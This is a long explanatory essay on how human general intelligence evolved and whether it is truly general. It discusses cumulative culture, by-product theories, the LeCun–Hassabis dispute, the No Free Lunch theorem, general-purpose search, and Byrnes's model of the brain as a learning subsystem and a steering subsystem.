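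An experiment on accumulation gives the hypothesis more specific support. In 2012 Lewis Dean, Kevin Laland and colleagues gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a three-stage puzzle box, in which each stage built on the last and gave a better reward. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the final stage. Only one of 33 chimpanzees and none of the capuchins did. The children taught and imitated one another and shared rewards, and those who did so more got further. This makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to individual problem-solving.

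Under this hypothesis, social learning makes a good brain more useful, so animal species with more chances to learn from others should evolve to be better at solving problems alone. In 2016 Sofia Forss and colleagues compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in zoos. Bornean orangutans are the more solitary species in the wild. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as predicted. But two species provide only one comparison, and they differ in other ways, such as food supply.

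Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried in 2018 to work out which pressures could have produced a human-sized brain. Their mathematical model follows how a female divides her energy between growing and maintaining her brain, her body and her reproductive tissue. A larger brain uses more energy but gives her skills for obtaining it. The researchers varied the challenges she faced:

- ecological challenges, where she works alone against nature;
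- cooperative ones, where she works with others against nature;
- competition between individuals;
- competition between groups.

González-Forero and Gardner's model produced human-sized brains and bodies when 60% of the challenges were ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant. Cooperation tended to make brains smaller, because individuals could rely on their partners' brains and spend less energy growing their own. The ecological pressure was strong enough only if adults who were already skilled could still get substantially more energy by becoming more skilled. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, because there was always more to learn.

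The model is useful because it can test causes, whereas comparisons between species mostly find correlations. Its conclusion depends on the researchers' assumptions about how skill turns into energy. It also concerns brain size, and a brain could grow by becoming much better at a few things without becoming more general. For now, the model's results support culture and difficult environments over rivalry between individuals as causes of large brains. This weakens explanations of human intelligence based mainly on an arms race of scheming, but not those based on learning and cooperation.

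### Are the extra abilities by-products?

Even if our ancestors' tasks became more demanding, that wouldn't explain why a forager's brain can learn algebra. The remaining possibility is that this ability is a by-product of others that selection favoured. That could happen because a general learner picks up algebra easily, or because two specialised abilities share a part.

In Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist William Calvin proposes that such a shared part, the brain's machinery for planning throws, may also put words, plans and musical notes in order. A throw is too fast to correct midway, so the brain has to plan the whole movement in advance. The stone will hit the target only if it is released within a brief period, which Calvin calculates becomes eight times shorter when the distance doubles. Neurons fire at slightly irregular times, and averaging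 over N of them reduces the error only by a factor of √N, so making the timing eight times more precise takes 8² = 64 times as many neurons. If he is right about the shared machinery, selection for throwing could have improved the other abilities too.

Stroke patients who lose language after damage to the left side of the brain often also have trouble with unfamiliar sequences of hand movements, which is some evidence that language and hand movements share a mechanism. But a stroke can damage two neighbouring systems at once, so this isn't proof. Even if they do share a mechanism, throwing may have been only a minor influence on a system that evolved mainly for language.

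Pinker explains our ability to do science in a similar way, although he considers reasoning itself an adaptation. He thinks that people reuse their understanding of space and force for abstract subjects, a process he calls metaphorical abstraction. In English a messenger can go from Paris to Istanbul, a light can go from green to red, and a meeting can go from three to four. The same logic also applies across subjects. If something has moved from X to Y, it is now at Y and wasn't before, just as a book that Michael has given Lisa is now hers and wasn't before. A mind that can reason about places can use the same steps to reason about ownership, time or the value of a variable in an equation.

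Children's mistakes suggest that people do more than memorise phrases that use spatial words for time. One child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", using "behind" to mean "after". Experiments also find that spatial reasoning interferes with thoughts about time and possession. *Did humans evolve to fill a "cognitive niche"?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) calls Pinker's account of abstract thought a by-product explanation. That is right about calculus, but Pinker thinks the ability to extend ideas to new domains evolved because it let people draw more inferences in those domains. He is less clear about which ancestral problems made this ability useful.

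By-products should often be harder to use than the abilities that selection favoured, and abstract thought fits this pattern well. Nearly all children learn to speak without lessons, while algebra takes years of school. Pinker points out that in most times and places people have had exact words only for "one", "two" and "many", and that untrained people's ideas about physics resemble medieval theories more than Newton's. The need for teaching also explains most of Wallace's gap between the mathematician and the forager. The mathematician had teachers, as well as numerals and textbooks that thousands of people had developed over many centuries.

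Reading is probably the clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors could not read until the last few centuries. Yet children from any population can learn to read. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others have found that readers of very different scripts use roughly the same area of the left visual cortex, an area that evolved to recognise other things.

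Culture can reveal hidden abilities in apes too. *The Evolution of Intelligence* describes a task in which a chimpanzee points to one of two amounts of food and receives the other. Chimpanzees looking at real food kept pointing to the larger amount, even though pointing to the smaller one would have earned them more. Those who had learned number symbols solved the task when they were shown numerals instead. Wild chimpanzees don't need numerals, yet this human invention let these animals reason in a way they otherwise couldn't. Conversely, a person who misses out on culture may lack abilities that most humans have. Calvin recounts the neurologist Oliver Sacks's description of Joseph, a deaf boy who had learned no language by the age of 11. He could perceive and categorise things normally, but seemed unable to plan or to think about possibilities. We can't separate the effects of lacking language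 from those of everything else Joseph had missed, but his case fits the idea that some of what looks like raw human intelligence comes from culture.

In 2024, González-Forero went further and proposed that the large brain itself was a by-product. His new model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species on the human branch of the family tree, starting from ancestors the size of australopithecines, which lived in Africa several million years ago. In the model, selection favoured females with more mature ovarian follicles, which contain the eggs, and so greater fertility. Selection did not directly favour larger brains, but brain size rose along with fertility because development linked the two traits. The link appeared only when individuals faced a difficult environment and, apparently, had cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones discovered.

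This would be a serious exception to the rule that organs that use a lot of energy must directly provide enough benefit to justify it. But brains in the model were still useful, because they provided the skills that supplied energy. The result is also very new and depends on a developmental link that researchers would have to confirm in real animals.

Genetics might help decide between these explanations. Pinker predicts that genes with particular effects on intelligence, language or social behaviour will show signs of selection in the human line. Such signs should be less common if brains grew mainly because of a link with fertility. One of his main examples was FOXP2, a gene whose mutations cause serious speech problems. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined it in a more diverse group of people and found no evidence of recent selection. Selection may still have happened earlier,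 since Neanderthals shared the two changes in its protein that distinguish humans from chimpanzees. Nobody has yet tested enough genes in this way to settle the question.

### Why did reasoning and cumulative culture appear together?

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, has asked why humans developed general reasoning and the ability to support cumulative culture at about the same time, when the two seem to be different abilities. If either could explain human success, it would be a strange coincidence for one species to acquire both.

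One answer is that their ancestors needed the same ability for a different purpose. The physicist David Deutsch argues that nobody can learn a complicated skill just by copying movements. A learner has to work out what the teacher is trying to do, which takes the same creativity as inventing something. On his view, early humans mostly used their creativity to keep traditions going. This would explain why the stone handaxe remained almost unchanged for over a million years, although a species with little creativity might have left the same record.

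The two abilities may also have helped each other evolve. Better reasoners can consider more possibilities, so they gain more from other people's information, and that information gives them more to reason from. This explanation does not require a single faculty, and it fits González-Forero's models, in which culture keeps extra skill worthwhile.

A simple calculation suggests that they need not even have appeared together. Suppose a group invents 2 new techniques each generation, plus 2 for every 100 it already has, because people get ideas for new techniques from old ones. The group also forgets some of its techniques.

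| Share forgotten per generation | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|
| 10% | levels off at 25 techniques |
| 3% | levels off at 200 techniques |
| 1% | grows without limit |

These numbers are invented, but growth takes off whenever a group develops new techniques from its existing ones faster than it forgets old ones. Better reasoning speeds up invention, while better teaching, longer lives or more contact between groups slow forgetting. A species could therefore reason well for hundreds of thousands of years and still accumulate few techniques. Once its teaching improved enough, signs of reasoning and culture would appear together in the archaeological record, because even brilliant ideas leave few traces if they die with their inventors.

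Civilisation appeared long after modern brains did. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and the first cities came later. Calvin describes a creative explosion about 50,000 years ago, when people who had long looked like us "finally began acting like us", and suspects a change in the brain. In *From hominins to humans* (2011), the philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that this kind of breakthrough doesn't fit the evidence, because many signs of modern behaviour appeared and disappeared both before and after it. He thinks people began to behave in modern ways when they could pass on what they knew reliably enough for it to accumulate.

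The ancestry of living people supports Sterelny's view. The ancestors of southern Africa's San began to separate from those of most other people over 200,000 years ago, and the first Australians had left Asia by about 50,000 years ago. Children from all these populations can learn mathematics and science. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors already had the ability to learn them. Later mixing between populations might have spread some improvements, so this isn't proof, but a final genetic change just before civilisation looks unlikely.

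### Are humans just past the threshold?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, makes the same argument, reasoning that if less intelligence had been enough, an earlier and less intelligent species would already have built one. Both use this to argue that minds far more capable than ours are possible.

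This is the threshold version of minimal generality, and its central claim is right. Only about 500 generations passed between the first farms and the first computers, too few for a species to get much cleverer. How far a species ends up past the threshold depends on how fast its ability was rising when it crossed and how long it then took to develop technology.

The 300,000-year gap seems to be a problem, though perhaps a small one. Brain size in the human line rose from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over about four million years, or about 225 per million years. At that average rate, a delay of 300,000 years would add 68 cubic centimetres, or 5% of a modern brain. Healthy adults commonly differ by more than that. Brain size is only a rough guide to ability, and a change in how the brain was organised could have mattered far more. Still, a long delay by itself doesn't show that humans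 greatly overshot the threshold.

A more serious difficulty is that something other than a lack of intelligence may have delayed farming. During the last ice age, the climate was colder and much less stable. After it ended, people took up farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years. Their brains are unlikely to have all crossed a threshold in the same short period. More probably, people had been clever enough to farm for a long time, but the climate had prevented it. In that case, the date of the first farms can't show how much intelligence farming required.

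Humans may not have been the first species to cross the threshold, either. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and died out roughly 40,000 years ago, before the climate settled. Nobody knows whether they could have developed farming and writing. If they could have, *Homo sapiens* was one of at least two capable species, and whatever helped it survive might have put it well above the threshold.

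The threshold of ability needed to invent modern technology also applies more to a population than to a person. Wallace noted that the best mathematics students at Cambridge often scored over thirty times as many marks as those at the bottom of the honours list. A civilisation can depend on inventions that very few of its members could have made, provided the rest can learn to use them. The average human might therefore be below the threshold while humanity as a whole is above it. A larger, better-connected population could perhaps have invented the same technology with less ability per person.

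Humans are plausibly near the minimum intelligence needed to develop technology, but being the first species to do so doesn't establish that. Even if they are near it, their minds need not be narrow, since a species could be only just clever enough for technology and still be able to learn about almost anything. Being near the minimum also doesn't show how high the maximum is, so Bostrom needs separate arguments for minds far above ours. He points out that neurons signal far more slowly than electronic circuits and that a human brain has to fit inside a skull.

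## Are humans general, or specialists who cannot see their limits?

People can judge how general the human mind is only from problems they know about, and those may be mostly the problems it is good at. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks human generality is an illusion for this reason. According to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he told an audience in Paris that human intelligence is "quite specialized" and that "artificial general intelligence" is therefore a misnomer.

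The argument became a public dispute in December 2025. LeCun was leaving Meta when he appeared on *EP20* (2025) of The Information Bottleneck podcast, dated 15 December. He called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", and Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right. In February 2026 LeCun and three co-authors published a longer defence, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which argues that evolution made humans very good at the tasks their survival depended on and left them incapable of most others.

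### What chess shows

Part of their case is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room, are very hard to automate, while some they find hard, such as chess, turned out to be much easier. The usual explanation is that natural selection worked on vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how difficult these are, while chess feels hard because no part of the brain evolved for it.

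Goldfeder and colleagues then conclude that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because with modern computers it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. On the podcast, LeCun said humans play worse because their brains lack the speed and memory to search through enough possible moves and replies.

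Carlsen's limits alone show only how well humans play chess, and a mind can be mediocre at everything and still be broad. Hassabis replied that it's amazing humans invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

The chess example is more persuasive combined with Moravec's paradox. A phone can beat Carlsen at chess, while moving safely around an unfamiliar kitchen probably takes much more computing power. If we rank tasks by how much computation they take, humans therefore succeed at harder tasks and fail at easier ones. Humans would count as patchy on the measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed, under which an agent is fully general if it solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it.

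But that result depends on the scale. Programs that teach themselves chess play millions of games, far more than Carlsen could play in a lifetime. If we rank tasks by how much practice a learner needs, humans look rather good at chess.

### Problems that people don't notice

People wouldn't notice a limit to their understanding if it also hid the problems beyond it. LeCun argued for such hidden limits in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he treats each as carrying one bit. He imagines a device that shuffles these signals in a fixed but random order. The device destroys no information, but he thinks the visual cortex could never learn to see with it in place, because signals from points close together in the world would reach neurons that aren't connected to one another.

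LeCun also argues that the visual cortex can compute only a minute share of the possible yes-or-no rules for classifying these signals. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a rule can assign yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) rules. Three bits allow 256 rules, and five allow more than 4 billion. With a million bits, writing down one arbitrary rule would take 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with 301,030 digits.

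LeCun compares what people miss to the motions of molecules in a gas. People know simple laws relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and they lump the motions of individual molecules together as heat. If much of the world has no pattern that humans can use, people will probably dismiss it as noise rather than see it as a problem they have failed to solve.

The counting argument is correct, but it applies to every physical object. No computer that could fit in the universe could store an arbitrary rule of this kind, so nothing is general by this standard, whether human or beaver. Nearly all the rules a brain can't store are patternless lists of answers, of little use to any mind. LeCun himself accepts that humans are general across everything they can imagine, though he thinks this is a tiny part of what is possible.

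The example of the shuffled signals is a better argument, but it applies only to vision. An engineer who received a camera with shuffled pixels could work out their original order by measuring which pixels tend to have similar brightness. People can therefore use reasoning to solve a problem that their visual cortex can't. The example shows that human minds have specialised parts, but not that the whole mind is equally specialised.

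### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search methods in 1997. A similar theorem applies to learning. Roughly, if all possible problems are equally likely, every method does equally well on average, so a method that beats guessing on some problems must do worse than guessing on others.

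For example, suppose a forager finds small, medium and large berries, and each size is either safe or poisonous, which makes eight possible worlds. She has tasted the small and medium ones and has to predict whether the large ones are safe. A "same" rule predicts that large berries are like medium ones, and an "opposite" rule predicts that they are unlike them.

| Small | Medium | Large | "Same" rule | "Opposite" rule |
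|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| safe | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | safe | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | poisonous | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | safe | wrong | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight worlds. No rule can do better, because whatever the forager has tasted, large berries are safe in one of the two remaining worlds and poisonous in the other.

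The tie depends on giving every world the same weight. If berries of neighbouring sizes are alike 80% of the time, the "same" rule is right 80% of the time and the "opposite" rule only 20%. A few other balanced weightings also produce a tie, but there's no reason to expect the real world to match one of them. Nearby things there tend to be alike, objects persist and events have causes. A mind that relies on such regularities can do well on a very wide range of problems.

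The theorem also implies that specialists do no better than generalists when all problems are equally likely. It shows that a successful mind has to make assumptions about its world. This doesn't mean the mind must be narrow, since some assumptions hold almost everywhere.

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of resources. If a mind divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This is really a separate argument, and it assumes that every task needs its own share. But many tasks can use the same method, as when one method of addition works for infinitely many sums.

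Tasks do sometimes interfere with one another, though. The paper cites research on neural networks in which learning several tasks at once can make performance worse, although tasks that share structure can help one another. It also cites ecologists who observe that a generalist organism never has the ideal combination of traits for any one environment. We should therefore expect a specialist to outperform a generalist at the specialist's own task. How much a generalist loses depends on how much its tasks have in common, which we can't learn from the theorem.

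### General or universal?

Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but he objects that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to do well in all computable environments. Hassabis seems to use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

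Hassabis bases this on the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that follows a short list of rules and has an unlimited tape for memory. With the right program, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. He says human brains and the large AI models called foundation models are approximately Turing machines.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they haven't confused the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is obviously close to a Turing machine. Even if it is close, they argue, people have finite time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

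Hassabis is right that a person with a pencil and enough paper could in principle compute anything, since they could follow any computer program by hand. But at one step per second, they would need about 32 years to do what a processor running a billion steps per second does in one second, so this ability would be of little use when time is limited. Someone would also have to come up with the program, which is much harder than following it.

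The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since both think that finite minds specialise and that humans can learn an impressive range of skills. The paper's proposed goal for AI, "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", is a system that can learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. That system would be more general than any person, in the ordinary sense of "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about a word, and reply that the word matters when it names a field's goal, because researchers who think humans are general may settle for imitating them.

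People still disagree about whether humans adapt well only "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", in the paper's words. The claim is false if that range covers only what our ancestors actually did, since people can learn surgery and the violin. If the range includes everything that uses planning, careful movement and abstract thought, it excludes very little that anyone has tried to learn. The paper gives no independent way to decide where the range ends.

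Chollet takes a position between these two, that human cognition is general but only within a limited scope. One of his examples is that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but much worse at finding the longest one. The two problems look almost the same mathematically, but only short routes mattered to animals that had to walk.

Goldfeder and colleagues call "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms, but it isn't one if generality is always relative to a range of tasks. A hospital is called general because it treats many illnesses, even though it doesn't repair cars. Chollet's view also allows for degrees of generality, because one mind's scope can be wider than another's.

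### Is generality all or nothing?

AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis claims in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it, with no degrees in between.

His main analogy is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A basic calculator doesn't have it, and adding buttons for particular sums wouldn't help. A machine that can store results, repeat steps and choose its next step based on what it has stored can have it. The threshold is sharp, but a very simple machine can cross it and, given enough memory, imitate any other computer.

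Ruthenis argues that humans have crossed a similar threshold. People can form a concept of any mathematical object and treat a complicated one as a single unit, as when they think of a crowd of traders as a market. He reasons that if everything in the world can be described mathematically, people can understand any of it. Limited memory and speed make some systems harder to understand, but pen and paper help.

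He also thinks any general mind would need this ability. The world is too big to fit inside a mind that is part of it, so the mind has to simplify. It can't know in advance which concepts it will need, so it has to be able to plan with whatever concepts it forms. Someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses, for instance, can hear the rules and work out that the centre square is valuable before playing a game.

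The analogy also suggests an objection. Ordinary computers crossed the threshold for universality decades ago without becoming intelligent, even though programmers have often combined them with planning methods. A low threshold doesn't show how easily a system can acquire useful skills, because something still has to find the right program. There are about 10³⁰ possible programs of 100 bits. Testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, and most useful programs are far longer.

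Perhaps many animals have also crossed the threshold, and humans moved ahead because language and culture let them accumulate better concepts. A defender of the binary view could answer that new concepts are useless to a mind that can't plan with them, so culture itself requires general intelligence. But the chimpanzees that had learned numerals, a human invention, could use them in a new task, even though chimpanzees have nothing like human culture. That is some evidence against a sharp line between humans and other apes, although it doesn't rule out a line further back in evolution.

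Ruthenis also assumes too quickly that people can understand whatever they can describe. A person can follow the algebra of 16-dimensional space without being able to picture it. Whether that counts as understanding depends on what the person needs to do. A system might also have so many interacting parts that no useful summary of it exists, and then describing each part wouldn't help much in understanding the whole.

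The binary claim is hard to test, as Ruthenis partly admits. A mind's general component might at first have few resources, be used rarely, or lose out to instincts and habits, so the mind would behave much like one without it. He says that even humans aren't generally intelligent when they aren't concentrating. Language models raise the same problem. They can work out 3 + vulpnftj after learning that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1. Ruthenis thinks they do this by filling a blank in a template they already have, and he argues that such systems can look general without being able to make new templates. Researchers would probably have to look inside a system as well as test its behaviour to tell whether it is general.

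### Many specialists and a thin general layer

A weak general component among powerful specialised ones also fits what is sometimes called the ensemble view, in which the specialised components do most of a person's thinking. Some of these are inherited, such as those for recognising faces, and others are learned, such as those for reading. The general component keeps track of the goal, chooses which specialised components to use, and works step by step when none of them fits the problem.

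Goldfeder and colleagues support much of this when they call human intelligence a collection of specialised capabilities and the brain "a system of systems". They mention partly similar AI models that send each input to a few specialised parts of the network.

The ensemble view gives a simple explanation of Moravec's paradox. To multiply 47 by 36 mentally, a person might work out that 47 × 30 is 1,410, hold that number in memory while finding that 47 × 6 is 282, and then add the two to get 1,692. Each step is easy, but the thin general layer has to do them nearly one at a time. The visual system, by contrast, handles signals from about a million nerve fibres at once. People can therefore do a great deal of computation when they look around a room and still struggle with a multiplication that a cheap calculator does instantly.

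It also explains how people become good at chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed players a chessboard and asked them to reconstruct the position. A master remembered positions from real games much better than a beginner did, but the advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Years of practice had given the master something like a specialised skill for recognising positions from real games, which was little help with other arrangements of the same pieces. If learned skills like this gradually take over, that would also fit the finding that g matters less after enough practice at an unchanging task.

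The ensemble view could explain almost anything, since its defenders can credit any narrow ability to a specialist and any broad one to the general layer. The view makes a clearer prediction if the general layer has a small, fixed capacity. Remembering a string of digits while working should then harm people's performance on unfamiliar problems much more than on practised ones. Experiments on doing two things at once have often found that practice reduces interference between the tasks, as this version predicts. But practice could also make a general process more efficient, so these results don't show that a separate specialist has taken over.

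### What selection could have built

If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, humans have little excess generality to explain, and people should learn much less easily as tasks lose the regularities of ancestral life. If Hassabis is right, there is a lot to explain, but the ancestral version of minimal generality could still be true, provided that a broad learning system was the least demanding way to meet the needs of hunting and gathering.

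Whether generality comes in degrees matters more. If it does, as Chollet's view allows, selection can stop early, adding domains only while each one brings in more energy than it uses.

Suppose instead that generality is binary. The complete mechanism needs 9 units of energy, an incomplete one gives no benefit, and flexible thought brings in 3 units in each domain that the species faces. Four domains bring in 12 units, so selection can favour the complete mechanism, which also lets the species learn in every other domain. Two domains would bring in only 6 units, and the mechanism would not spread. Because selection cannot favour an incomplete mechanism, ancestral tasks determine whether a species becomes general but not how general it becomes. Selection could still limit how powerful the mechanism is, by giving it little brain tissue or letting instincts override it.

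But an all-or-nothing mechanism would be hard to evolve. If its parts were useless until all of them were in place, selection would face the same problem as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where 19 correct switches were no better than none. The parts probably had earlier uses, such as remembering routes or planning how to get at hidden food, and a later change connected them. Selection could then have improved each part gradually, even if connecting them suddenly increased breadth.

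On the ensemble view, minimal generality could be true of most specialists but false of the layer that connects them. A forager might need such a layer just to switch between tracking, sharing food and watching for danger. If the same layer can also connect specialists acquired through learning, extra breadth might need very little more brain tissue. Most of the resources would go into practice, so a person might be able to learn almost any trade but have time to become good at only a few.

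## How do fixed drives and general search work together?

A general layer that chooses among specialised abilities still needs goals. Fixed drives, which are inherited motivations such as hunger or fear, could supply them. Learning would build a model of the world, and search would use that model to find a way for the animal to reach its goals.

Suppose a woman is walking to a town across dry country when her water runs out. Thirst makes water matter more than arriving on time. She remembers a well in a ruined village near the road and plans a detour that will still get her to town before dark. Because every generation of her ancestors needed water, natural selection could have given her the thirst, but it could not have given her the location of the well or the plan for reaching it.

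### How general-purpose search works

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts many kinds of goal and returns a plan for reaching whichever one it is given. This covers only the planning; gathering information, building the model and carrying out the plan are separate jobs.

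Wentworth thinks people mostly search by starting from constraints that rule out many plans at once. With four hours of daylight left, the traveller can dismiss every well more than four hours away without thinking about the individual turns. Details such as which side of a boulder to walk on can wait. Many people imagine search as generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, which quickly becomes hopeless because the number of possible plans grows explosively with the number of choices.

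The same search process can also switch to a new goal. If rain fills the traveller's bottle, she can use the process to find the quickest way to town. It can also call on itself to solve part of a problem, which computer scientists call recursion. The well has no rope, so "get a rope" becomes a goal. A nearby farm may have one, so "reach the farm" becomes another. Wentworth argues that this is a reason to expect general search to evolve, or to arise in trained networks, since a process that could plan only for wells couldn't work out how to get a rope or reach a farm. If he's right, even a species with very few drives could benefit from planning in many domains, because one drive can lead to many kinds of subproblem.

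A planner also needs heuristics, which are rough guides to the possibilities it should examine first. Different domains need different heuristics, since a good one for walking is useless for settling an argument. Wentworth argues that a general planner can produce its own by problem relaxation, instead of inheriting a separate one for every domain. It drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the original one.

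One of his examples is a maze. Without the walls, the shortest route would be a straight line, so straight-line distance can guide a search through the real maze. Suppose the ruined village is a maze of walled alleys and the traveller has a map. The well is 400 metres east and 300 metres north of the gate, and two alleys lead from the gate.

- The east alley reaches a junction after 400 metres. The well is 300 metres from there in a straight line, so any route through this junction is at least 700 metres long.
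- The west alley reaches a junction after 300 metres. The well is about 762 metres from there in a straight line, so any route through this junction is at least 1,062 metres long.

She therefore traces the east alley first. If the winding path from its junction to the well is 500 metres long, the whole route is 900 metres. No route can be shorter than a straight line, so any route through the west junction must be longer than this, and she can ignore everything beyond that junction. If the winding path were 800 metres long, the whole route would be 1,200 metres, and the west alley would be worth checking. A*, a standard computer method for finding routes, works this way.

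Straight-line distance would be just as useful for finding the village's temple or the way out. Wentworth argues that heuristics generally depend more on the environment than on the goal, because the same few constraints make many different goals difficult. Someone short of time can start planning almost anything, from a meeting to a holiday, by looking for a gap in the calendar. People can also save effort by remembering solutions to common subproblems, such as where to borrow a rope.

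The maze example shows that a general method for producing heuristics is possible. The evidence that people plan this way is weaker, because Wentworth relies mostly on examples of everyday reasoning, much of which he thinks is subconscious. His definition of search is also so broad that it could include a formula that solves every problem in some large class in one step, which few people would call searching. And the planner still has to choose which constraints to drop, which raises the frame problem again. Ignoring the walls gives the traveller a useful heuristic, but ignoring her need for water removes her reason to leave the road.

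### A learning subsystem and a steering subsystem

Search doesn't explain why the traveller wants water. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Asterisk), has proposed a model of the brain in which all motivation ultimately comes from a small inherited part (*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: 3. Two subsystems*).

The learning subsystem, as Byrnes calls it, makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes thinks it learns from scratch, meaning that its general layout and learning methods are inborn, but its outputs are useless at first and improve only with experience.

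The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains inherited rules for many situations, such as producing goosebumps in the cold. It also sends the learning subsystem signals that act as rewards and punishments. A squirrel's steering subsystem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward gaining status, so the two would learn different skills even with similar learning machinery.

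In this model, the traveller's steering subsystem can detect that her body is short of water and reward her for drinking. It has no information about wells, but she has learned that they contain water, so her inherited drive to drink can make a particular well attractive to her.

Byrnes uses the model to explain why mammals process what they see in two places. An expanding dark shape overhead often means that a bird is attacking, and mice run from such shapes by instinct. A mouse's visual cortex might also learn to recognise them, but the genome can't specify which neurons will do so. An inborn escape response therefore needs its own detector, which Byrnes places in the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem. Similarly, an inherited drive can respond directly to a sweet taste but not to debt or soy sauce, because each person has to learn those concepts.

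The strongest recent evidence for some division between fixed drives and general search comes from cell maps of the mouse brain. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) point out that the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions have the greatest variety of neurons. The cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons but mostly repeat the same types. This makes sense if a learning system grows by adding copies of a standard circuit, while each new drive or reflex needs its own circuit. Experiments on rodents also show that stimulating particular groups of cells can produce thirst, itching or nausea.

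The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its evidence supports the hypothalamus half of Byrnes's model better than the cortex half. We would expect a wide variety of cells in the hypothalamus if it contains many inherited drives. But a cortex with few cell types could still inherit useful connections between its cells, so it need not start out blank.

Neuroscientists dispute whether it does. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes expects support from many researchers who model the brain as a network that starts without knowledge. He expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker, and from people who think evolution gives the cortex something like the pretraining of an artificial network.

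In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them. When young rats first explore outside the nest, their hippocampus immediately starts to map the space.

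The first two findings don't count strongly against Byrnes, because the inherited knowledge could be in the steering subsystem. He thinks the human brainstem similarly directs newborns' attention to faces. The rats' maps are harder for him to explain, since the hippocampus belongs to his learning subsystem, but an inborn learning method might produce a map very quickly. The two sides agree that animals inherit a great deal but disagree about how much of it is in the cortex and other learning regions.

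Another objection is that the model resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which mammals added newer layers of brain on top of a reptilian one. Byrnes rejects that history and says that the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, which then changed in size and complexity. The telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the cortex and striatum, makes up 22% of the brain's volume in frogs, 51% in chickens, 77% in some parrots, 79% in chimpanzees and 87% in humans. This supports his view that flexible behaviour needs a large learning system, although comparing a few species can't show that size is the cause.

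### What rats blame for illness

Evolution can also influence what an animal learns from an experience. Rats, for example, link an illness to food more readily than to other possible causes. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested how selective this tendency is.

In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats water sweetened with a little saccharin. Each lick of the spout also set off a light and a noise, so all the rats experienced the taste, light and noise together. The researchers then made some rats ill with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. After several rounds of this, they tested the rats' response to the taste separately from their response to the light and noise.

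| What had followed drinking | Sweet water | Bright, noisy water |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | Rats avoided it | Rats still drank it |
| Shock | Rats still drank it | Rats avoided it |

The rats learned to avoid the sweet taste when illness followed it, and the light and noise when shock followed them, so the difference can't be explained by the taste being easier to notice. That could have been the explanation if shock had had no effect.

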